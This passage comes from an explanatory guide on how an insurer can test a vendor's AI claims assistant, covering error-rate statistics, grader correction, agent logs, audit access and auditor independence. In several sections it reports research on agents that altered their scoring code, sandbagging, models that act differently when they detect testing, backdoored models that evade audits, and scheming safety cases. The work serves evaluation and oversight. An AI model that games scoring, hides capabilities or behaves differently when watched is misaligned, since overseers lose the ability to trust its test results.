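Miller recommends a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which works well for large tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it fails for small ones. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a test finds no errors, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as if it were certain that the system never makes errors. For 0 errors in 400 trials, the Wilson interval extends from 0 to about 1%.

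The insurer's entire interval is above 2%, so the vendor's claim seems to have failed. If the insurer stopped here, it would probably ask for a refund.

### Correct for the grader's mistakes

The grader also makes mistakes. To find out how often, claims handlers mark some answers themselves and compare their marks with the grader's. Suppose they mark 30 answers wrong and 300 right, and the grader flags 27 of the wrong ones (90%) and 9 of the right ones (3%).

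*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. It matched the human labels on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which are realistic numbers for a good grader.

A 3% rate of false alarms sounds small, but nearly all of the assistant's answers are right, so it applies to nearly all of them. If *e* is the true error rate, the share of answers the grader flags should be

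0.90*e* + 0.03(1 − *e*).

Setting this equal to the observed 0.045 and solving for *e* gives

*e* = (0.045 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 0.017.

The corrected estimate is 1.7%. About 12 of the 18 flags are probably false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates used here.

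The same correction lowers the top of the interval from 7.0% to about 4.6%, and the bottom from 2.9% to slightly below zero, which is treated as zero. The corrected interval includes 2%, so the test neither refutes nor confirms the vendor's claim.

Even this interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if 90% and 3% were exact. If the grader's false-alarm rate were really 2%, the estimate would be 2.8%, and if it were 4%, the estimate would be 0.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes this uncertainty. With 30 wrong and 300 right answers checked by hand, the top of the interval rises to about 5.3%. The formula also shows that when errors are this rare, the handlers should check roughly a dozen right answers for every wrong one, because false alarms cause most of the uncertainty.

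At an error rate of 2%, handlers would have to read about 1,500 answers to find 30 wrong ones. Instead, the insurer can take some wrong answers from earlier versions of the assistant and write others itself. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when wrong answers are more common in the checking set than in the test, as long as the grader is equally good at spotting them in both. But invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the 90% figure is too high.

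### When the correction misleads

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when a grader is weak, or when it is checked on one model's answers and then used on another's. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by adding the share of wrong answers it catches to the share of right answers it passes, then subtracting 1. A perfect grader scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The insurer's grader scores 0.87.

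In one of Fiedler's examples, the same grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 on another's. Applying the same correction to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The insurer would face the same risk if its vendor switched to another model, so handlers would have to check the grader again on the new model's answers before trusting its marks.

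The grader also needs the experts' rules. Goldfarb and colleagues gave two AI coding agents examples without expert labels and asked them to devise their own way of judging sources. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the agents scored 0.03 and 0.30 for agreement with experts about which sources were bad. The grader built on the experts' standards scored 0.79 on answers not used to develop it. The agents had only one round of revision, so this comparison probably overstates the advantage of the experts' method, but the gap is large.

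Goldfarb and colleagues accept a grader if its F1 score is above 0.70. F1 combines the share of real errors that a grader catches with the share of its flags that are correct, so it depends heavily on how common errors are. The insurer's grader would score about 0.93 on a test set in which half the answers were wrong, but about 0.50 on real traffic, where 1.7% are wrong. A vendor that quotes an F1 score should also report what share of the test answers were wrong.

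### Let people settle it

The quickest next step is for claims handlers to read the 18 flagged answers, which might take an hour. If 14 or more are real errors, the claim has failed, and nobody needs to read the other answers, since any errors the grader missed would only raise the error rate.

More likely, about six will be real errors. That doesn't refute the claim, but confirming it with 400 answers would take two errors or fewer, so the insurer needs more cases. The plan should have said in advance that this result would call for more cases, because a company that keeps extending a test until it likes the result will eventually get one it likes.

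Suppose the insurer runs 3,000 fresh questions and the grader flags 116 answers. Handlers read all 116 and find 27 real errors, which is 0.9% of the 3,000. They also read a random 600 of the 2,884 answers that the grader passed, and find no errors. The interval for the confirmed error rate runs up to about 1.3%. Because the handlers found no errors in the 600, missed errors could make up at most about 0.6% of all answers. Even adding these two upper limits gives only about 1.9%, so the claim passes.

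The handlers read 716 answers instead of 3,000. If they had chosen those 716 at random and found 7 errors, the upper end of the interval would have been 2.0%, and the claim would still have been in doubt. Sorting the answers with the grader therefore helped, though less than vendors of automated graders might suggest.

For a small test, the insurer would have done better without a grader. Checking the grader took 330 readings. If handlers had instead read 330 of the test answers and found 6 errors, the interval would have been about 0.8% to 3.9%, narrower than the 0 to 5.3% obtained with the grader. Lee and colleagues reached a similar result using votes from Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard later renamed LMArena. None of the seven graders they examined on those votes did better than putting the same effort into human marking, though one did on an easier benchmark.

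### Repeated wordings are not new cases

Suppose the insurer had collected only 80 questions and reached 400 by writing each one in five ways. If the assistant misunderstands the rule on burst pipes, it will probably get several of those five wrong together. The *correlation* between answers to the same question measures this, and runs from 0, when each wording is like a separate question, to 1, when all five always succeed or fail together. With *m* wordings per question and a correlation of *r*, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is

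*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) = 400 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 133.

The interval for 4.5% then widens from 2.9%–7.0% to about 2.1%–9.5%, before any correction for the grader. The ordinary formula would therefore make the test look much more precise than it was.

Miller measured this effect on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. For DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping. For MGSM, which asks the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, it almost doubled. If an insurer translates its English questions into Polish, each question and its translation form a group. Questions about the same booklet may form a group too. Bowyer and colleagues found that with only a few groups, even the formula designed for grouped questions gives intervals that are too narrow, and they recommend Bayesian methods instead. *evalci* (2026)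 describes free software that handles repeated and paired questions.

Repeating a question in the same words also has limits. In an example where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, Miller calculates that asking each one twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Rewordings and repeats can still show whether the assistant gives different customers different answers, but the report should give the number of questions as 80.

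### Errors too rare to count

Some vendors claim error rates too low for an ordinary test to check. Pieces Technologies advertised fewer than one severe error in 100,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials would be (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. A test with no errors supports the claim at the usual 95% level only if that chance is 5% or less, which requires about 300,000 trials. Dividing 3 by the claimed rate gives approximately the same number. If one error turns up, the test has to grow to about 474,000 trials.

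Tests of self-driving cars have the same problem. Lin and colleagues cite a calculation that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show a difference in the rate of severe accidents.

An automated grader doesn't solve this. If it wrongly flags 3% of good answers, people will have to read about 9,000 false alarms in a test of 300,000 answers. A grader that flags few answers may be missing errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for customer-transaction agents in live use, which caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. If a grader catches one error in five and flags nothing in 300,000 answers, the result rules out only error rates above about 5 in 100,000.

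A deployer that receives such a claim can instead test the situations in which a severe error is most likely. If the insurer tries 300 hostile conversations and the assistant never promises to pay a claim, the failure rate in conversations like those is probably below 1%. The test doesn't measure the overall failure rate, but its result may be more useful to a claims department than a very low overall figure.

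### Assistants that take actions

The vendor also offers a version of the assistant that can change an address, add a driver to a policy or waive an excess. For this agent, the unit of the test is a whole task. If errors at each step were independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 20-step task without an error only 82% of the time. But the steps within a task affect one another, so a test of 400 tasks has 400 cases, even if the log contains 8,000 steps.

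The insurer builds a copy of its policy system with invented customers. Each task has a starting state, a request, a correct final state and a list of things the agent must not do. When a customer asks to add a driver, the agent should check the customer's identity, add the right person at the right premium, and change nothing else. If the insurer looked only at the final state, an agent that skipped the identity check would pass.

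Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, want evaluators to read the records of each step an agent takes. They collected cases in which agents had found the answers to a test online or altered the code that scored them. Faults in a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. In one benchmark, a scoring bug lowered a Claude model's result by 16%. When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs from an airline customer-service test, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the leading agents' measured success over five attempts by nearly 50%.

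The log should contain the agent's instructions, every tool it used, every reply it received and the final state. It should also contain what the grader saw and decided, because graders make mistakes on agents' work too.

Each task needs several runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends this and describes a study that used five runs per task. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs. It may always succeed at nine tasks in ten and always fail at the tenth, in which case the insurer can send the tenth to a human. Or it may have a 90% chance of success at every task, in which case it will succeed in all five runs of a task only 59% of the time, and the insurer can't predict which customers it will fail.

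In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. They measured whether agents behaved the same way each time, coped with small changes and recognised when they were likely to fail. Agents often handled broken tools well but could fail when someone reworded a request, according to the Princeton comment. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the insurer shouldn't assume that the results hold for a newer agent. The insurer can run the same checks by rewording requests, reordering the fields in its database and making a tool time out.

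Rabanser and colleagues keep rule violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. They measure how often an agent breaks a rule and separately grade how serious each violation is. The insurer can adopt this approach by deciding before the test which actions would stop the launch. An unauthorised payment might stop it even if it happened only once in 2,000 runs, while a badly formatted letter might never do so. A test that finds no violations may still not show how a model will behave in use, since some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

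### How mistakes show up in a report

A reader who wasn't involved in a test can often tell from its report what went wrong. The signs are the same in vendors' and deployers' reports.

| Mistake in the test | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Starting from the data at hand | The result measures something near the claim, such as complaints or customer ratings |
| Defining errors after seeing the answers | No dated plan, and exceptions that fit a few particular answers |
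| Choosing convenient cases | No account of where the questions came from, or a mix unlike the call records |
| Tuning on the test questions | Only one set of questions, and a much worse score on any new set |
| Letting the system change | No version or date, or errors that suddenly become more or less common partway through |
| Dropping awkward answers | The right answers, wrong answers and transfers don't add up to the number of questions |
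| Counting rewordings as new cases | The number of answers is a multiple of the number of questions, with an interval to match the larger number |
| Trusting the grader | No human marks, or a single figure for "agreement" |
| Testing too few cases | "0% errors" with no interval |
| Running the test until it passes | One result, with no mention of how many runs there were |
| Marking only an agent's final result | A success rate, with no logs and no count of broken rules |

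The single agreement figure deserves particular suspicion. The insurer's grader agrees with its claims handlers on about 97% of answers. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with them on about 98%, because about 98% of the answers are right.

A wrong answer key is harder to spot, because the report looks normal. The Princeton researchers found such errors in the airline test's parent benchmark, where agents that were correct and confident lost marks for overconfidence. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's score for predicting its own failures improved. At the insurer, someone has to check a few answers marked wrong and a few marked right against the booklet.

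## Which claims need more than query access

The insurer tested the assistant with *query access*, also called black-box access: its staff sent questions and read the answers without seeing the model's internal workings. This was enough to check the 2% figure. The vendor also claims in its brochure that nobody can talk the assistant into approving a payment. The system card for the underlying model reports no sign of hidden aims, meaning goals that a model pursues without disclosing them.

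| Claim | Example | What queries can establish |
|---|---|---|
| An error rate, or a difference between groups | Fewer than 2% of answers misstate a policy, in English or in Polish | The rate, within a margin of error |
| A capability is present | The assistant can read a scanned policy | That the capability exists, after a few well-recorded successes |
| A capability is absent | Nobody can talk the assistant into approving a payment | That the claim is false, or how hard the testers tried |
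| Hidden aims are absent | The model never steers customers away from claiming when nobody is checking | That the claim is false, if a test happens to expose the aim |

One observation can prove that a behavior is possible. A tester who persuades the assistant to approve a payment on the 301st attempt has shown that it can be done, despite 300 earlier refusals. If the 301st attempt also fails, the insurer has learned only that these 301 attempts failed, and a cleverer caller may still succeed.

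An engineer can quickly check some claims about an assistant's actions from the list of its tools and permissions. If the assistant has no connection to the payment system, it can't pay anyone, whatever the caller says. This check is better evidence than any number of hostile conversations. The assistant could still promise to pay, so the insurer still has to test for that.

### Why passing a test can't prove absence

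*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that its maker tested mostly in dry weather and hardly ever in snow. An owner who drives in snow on nearly every trip can learn very little from the car's test record, even though the record is accurate.

*Triggers* are the inputs that set off the bad behaviour, and ε is their share of the test questions. As with very rare errors, a random test needs about 3/ε questions for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger, or 30,000 if ε is one in 10,000. The insurer's test of 3,000 questions would have had about a 26% chance.

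The estimated failure rate can be badly wrong as a result. Let δ be the triggers' share of real use, *L* the amount by which they raise the failure rate, and *m* the number of test questions. Srivastava proves that no way of analysing the results can guarantee an average error smaller than

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose a certain wording about flood damage appears in 1 in 10,000 test questions but in 1 in 5 real questions after a storm, and the assistant always answers those questions wrong. With 3,000 test questions, the formula gives about 3.7 percentage points, nearly twice the error rate the insurer was trying to check.

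This result assumes an evaluator who can't sample real use. That fits a laboratory testing a model before release better than the insurer, which drew its questions from a year of its own traffic. Srivastava's analysis also lets the evaluator who can see the model's internals sample real use, so part of that evaluator's advantage comes from the sampling. For problems like snow, a deployer's call records may be a better remedy than access to the internals. They would not help against a deliberately hidden trigger. Srivastava shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a trigger can be practically impossible to find without a secret key.

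### A published claim that a capability is absent

Google DeepMind has published a *safety case* for Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind argues that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because this would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Behavioural tests on substitute tasks indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

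Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praised the argument's clarity and the decision to publish the tests but identified serious gaps. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", and it limited the case to "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

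The reviewers also found little support for the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million, even though nobody was hiding anything. This was an accident rather than sabotage, but it shows how much damage a single change can do once it has passed ordinary checks.

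To fill these gaps, the reviewers needed definitions, a description of the system DeepMind was using, and DeepMind's analysis of how harm could arise. Access to Gemini's internals wouldn't have provided these. The reviewers also point out that this kind of claim goes out of date. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are working to add some of the abilities that the argument relies on the model lacking.

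### Fragile assurance

In May 2026 Seth and Sankarapu, in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, extended this worry to laws and codes of practice. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Rules on AI increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and can't help cause a catastrophe.
2. The evidence that developers supply consists mostly of behavioural tests and documents.
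3. A model that conceals a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so the record can't tell the two apart.
4. Telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model, which outside evaluators can rarely get.

The term *audit gap* refers to the difference between the access a rule assumes evaluators have and the access they actually have. A safety claim is called *fragile* if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't justify inferring the claim from what was measured. A fragile claim may still be true.

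The third step is the important one, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) supports it with a demonstration. The researchers modified a version of Llama 3 to follow one policy when its input contained signs of an evaluation and another when it didn't. Standard black-box audits could not distinguish it from a well-behaved model. This proves that such a model can be built, but it doesn't show that any vendor is selling one.

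Seth and Sankarapu measured the audit gap by colour-coding 21 laws, standards and voluntary codes. Green means that evaluators can routinely check what the rule requires, amber means they could with special arrangements, and red means the necessary access isn't in use at scale. Sixteen of the 21 were amber. Singapore's framework, which includes a testing toolkit called AI Verify, was part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution got no colour. The text mentions four red entries, but the table has only three: California's SB 53, the EU's rules for high-risk systems, and a California bill that the governor vetoed.

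These colours are weak evidence. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and they acknowledge that the coding is partly a judgement about what evaluators ought to be able to obtain. They code SB 53 red and the EU's rules for the most capable models amber, although both have the same access code, "behavioural" plus documents. SB 53 is red because they read it as requiring developers to establish that hidden objectives are absent. But the law requires developers to describe how they assessed catastrophic risk, which they can do honestly without proving anything. Seth and Sankarapu accept that many such rules may deliberately be meant to require a sound process instead of proof. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it allows fines.

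The argument doesn't depend on the colours, and it covers less than the title suggests. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural testing "often adequate" for properties of moderate consequence that evaluators can break into measurable parts, such as bias or robustness to particular inputs. Singapore's framework did best because much of it concerns claims about such properties. Most of the insurer's questions also concern claims of this kind.

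### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations. One of its simpler tools is the *linear probe*, a small classifier trained on the numbers a network computes as it processes text (its *activations*). Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious technique, did worse than simple probes or even random baselines.

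Because any one method may mislead, they propose three kinds of internal evidence for each claim. A probe would detect the property, an experiment that alters activations would show which parts of the model cause it, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training would show where it came from. An outside evaluator would reproduce all three in a sealed computing environment. They think probes and small-scale activation experiments are practical now for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

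Experiments with planted faults give some idea of how much internal access helps. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each to have one of 14 concealed behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version with various tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

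With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58% using only the outputs of the model under investigation. In this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings for the first to continue. Tools that read or altered a model's internals helped with some of the easier models but did little or nothing for the rest, and one made the agent much worse overall.

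Seth and Sankarapu cite AuditBench as a sign that internal audits are becoming practical, which is a generous reading, though AuditBench doesn't refute it. Every model tested had a hidden behaviour, and the auditing agent missed it in 42% of runs even with the best tool. If this agent found nothing, that would be poor evidence that a model had no hidden behaviour. The tool also needed an interface that accepts raw text outside the chat format, which customers of a finished product seldom have.

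*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides a capability during tests. One team prepared five models, some of them sandbagging, and another team had to identify which. Without permission to train the models, the second team classified one of the five correctly and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. With permission, it classified two correctly. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms.

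A little training on the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the honest models, so it did not reliably catch sandbagging, but it may be a good way to find out what a model can do. An evaluator checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack would therefore gain more from permission to train it than from permission to inspect its activations. Five models are too few to estimate a rate, and Taylor and colleagues note that models built to deceive may be harder to catch than models that learned to deceive by accident.

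### When the model recognises the evaluator

A model can behave differently in a test without having hidden aims. In August 2026 the nonprofit AI lab Transluce published *user awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues of models that answer differently according to who seems to be asking. The researchers gave Claude models 280 user identities: 70 people famous in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 invented members of the American public.

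The identities reached the model through Claude Code, a programming tool that includes the logged-in user's email address in the model's input. In tasks unrelated to the user, Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded other answers and responded to borderline harmful requests. Each task used the same 100 or so items for every identity.

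The effects were small on average. When the user was a famous person in AI rather than a member of the general public, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effects were much larger for a few individuals. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, that confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude gave substantive help with borderline requests 8 points more often. When the user was Emily Bender, it gave such help 13 points less often. The five identities with the largest overall effects all belonged to AI safety researchers.

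Invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an evaluator's email domain might matter even if the name is unknown. The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. Askell's identity lowered confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 of those 22.

Reading the model's reasoning is an unreliable check. The user's identity appeared in 64% of the reasoning records from GLM-4.6, an older model. It appeared in less than 3% of those from the newest Claude and GPT models, although these models still showed the behaviour. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

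This probably matters little for the insurer's error rate. Zhong and colleagues found the effects in matters of opinion and self-assessment, and their small pilots showed no clear effect on more objective tasks. They also measured responses to fixed prompts, not performance in real work. The insurer tested through the same chat window its customers use, where nothing has to identify the tester.

An outside evaluator who logs in with a work address should run the same cases under their own name and several ordinary customers' names, and report any difference. This is especially important when testing whether a system helps with doubtful requests. The same applies to an AI grader run from a researcher's account, though three of the four detailed marking guides that Zhong and colleagues tried removed the difference.

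Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, would go further. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes him as wanting to sample models when they don't detect that anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate problems. A deployer can easily do both by testing before launch and reading its logs afterwards.

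### What each level of access adds

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that people often treat as one: access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for evaluation. The table places the documents between query access and access to the model's internals.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it adds |
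|---|---|---|
| Queries | Inputs and outputs, and sometimes the model's reasoning or a version without safety training | Error rates, and faults that surface under ordinary testing |
| Documents | System prompt, tools and permissions, training data summaries, internal test reports | Reasons for a result, and places to look for faults |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Probabilities of each possible next word, some activations, permission to train the model further | More precise estimates, and abilities that prompting doesn't bring out |
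| Full internals ("white-box") | All activations, training signals and safety filters, and full control over further training | Tests of what causes a behaviour, and the widest search for hidden ones |

If the ordinary model declines to write an exploit, an evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is refusing. The evaluator can usually find out by testing a version without safety training, which requires only query access.

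Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Someone with detailed outputs can work out parts of a model's design, and a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators run approved analyses remotely. Some of the privacy technology they describe is still too slow or cumbersome for routine use at scale.

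Outside evaluators sometimes lack time more than access. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. That is enough time to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels. AL1 provides query access and minimal information, AL2 provides partial access to internals and substantial information, and AL3 provides full access to internals and comprehensive information. They believe the levels match the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", but the code doesn't specify this.

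None of these levels lets the evaluator question people at the company. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. This would put evaluators close to the people they need to question, but that closeness might compromise their independence.

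### The four AI Assurance Levels

Access determines what an auditor can examine. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to describe how far a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion, which is a separate matter. The levels apply to audits of companies that develop the most capable models.

| Level | Duration | Access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
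|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial internals, internal safety documents, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and undisclosed systems |
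| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it wants to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

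At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. That check would have caught that the model Meta entered on the leaderboard was different from the one it released.

The AAL labels don't match those of Charnock and colleagues. AAL-1 includes the model's raw scores for possible next words, which they count as partial internals. A deployer reading an audit report should therefore look for a list of what the auditor saw rather than rely on the level's name.

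Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of leading models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They regard the top two levels as not yet feasible. At those levels, an auditor must be confident that the company has withheld nothing important, and must watch continuously for small acts that can be serious but hard to detect. For example, an employee could quickly switch off a safety feature or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick.

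Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would reassure an auditor are often the ones a company most needs to protect. Cryptography may eventually help. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove a statement about its system without revealing the system, but current methods need too much computing power to be practical at this scale. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

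### What the insurer's questions need

| The insurer's question | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| How often does the assistant misstate a policy, and how badly? | Queries |
| Does the rate differ between languages or groups of customers? | Queries, with enough cases from each group |
| Does the assistant ever exceed its authority? | Queries, its list of permissions and the logs of its actions |
| Does its behaviour change over time? | Repeated queries, and notice of changes from the vendor |
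| Does the underlying model have hidden aims? | Full internals, training records and the developer's staff, and even these may not settle it |

The insurer can answer the first two questions using its own staff and questions from its customers. An audit of the model's developer would add almost nothing to those answers. At AAL-1, it would cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, and would not cover burst pipes. The next two questions need the vendor's cooperation, mostly in providing documents and logs, which a contract can require.

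The insurer could never settle the last question alone. It can catch an unwelcome tendency that appears in everyday conversations. If the assistant regularly discourages people from claiming, claims handlers will find examples, much as the agent in AuditBench reliably detected flattery and self-promotion by chatting. Searching for an aim that disappears whenever someone tests for it is a job for the developer and for auditors with far more access than a customer will get, and even they can't yet rule one out.

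However, the insurer can make it matter less whether the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish evidence about a model from *control*, which means arranging the model's use so that harm stays limited even if it is misaligned. Requiring a person to approve every payment is a form of control, provided the person reads what the assistant proposed.

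## Making an outside evaluator independent

Only the company that controls a model can grant deep access to it, so that company usually decides which evaluators get access and on what terms. Even an honest evaluator can produce a misleading report if they accept bad terms.

Suppose the insurer's vendor sends it an "independent evaluation" by a testing firm. Nobody told the firm what to write, but the vendor chose the firm, paid it, supplied the questions, ran the assistant on its own servers and had a month to comment on the draft. The insurer can't tell from the report's cover how much any of this affected the result.

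### Six things to check

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever supplies an evaluator's computers and model access can unduly influence it, as can the developer. The paper adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep operating. These points raise six questions about any particular report.

| Question | How the answer can tilt a report without anyone lying |
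|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator? | The vendor can choose a firm known for gentle reports, or one that knows nothing about insurance |
| Who pays? | A firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to give the vendor the benefit of the doubt |
| Who sets the questions? | The assistant can get an accurate score on an easy test |
| Who controls the computers and the model access? | The vendor can supply a different version, limit the number of queries or allow only a week |
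| Who may publish? | Good results come out quickly, and bad ones late or never |
| Who may end the arrangement? | The evaluator may avoid findings that would cost it access |

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, covers several of these points in its standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least open-ended query access, and ideally access to the model's internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and retry, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The testing firm in the example would fail on scope alone, because the vendor supplied the questions.

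AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. An evaluator could meet it this year and still need the same company's permission to do the work again next year. Adan and colleagues' framework deals with this by separating two kinds of power. *Design authority* is control over what to test, how to score it and what to conclude. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test depends on. Together they give four arrangements:

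| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure, at least partly | Someone else controls the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator designs the test** | Constrained independence (money and scale are the main limits) | Dependent innovation |
| **Someone else designs the test** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

The insurer designed its own test of 400 questions but still depended on the vendor to carry it out. The insurer's staff wrote the questions and the marking rules, while the vendor ran the assistant and could have switched it off.

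Adan and colleagues place Kenya's AI safety institute in the bottom right. In 2025, several governments' institutes tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The Kenyan researchers are co-authors of the report, so anyone who read only the author list would overestimate their control.

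Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that none without infrastructure authority had more than partial independence. This result is partly built into their method, because one of their tests for independence is whether evaluators can continue without risking their access, and an evaluator who borrows everything can't pass it. Distinguishing control over access from freedom to design tests is still useful to a buyer, because vendors that advertise that freedom may not mention who can cut off the access.

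### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly chose 233 for a new system with four changes:

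1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Other engineers went back and repeated about a fifth of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. When the researchers arranged their own measurements, 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented or adjusted them.

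Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that choosing a firm with a good reputation may not solve the buyer's problem.

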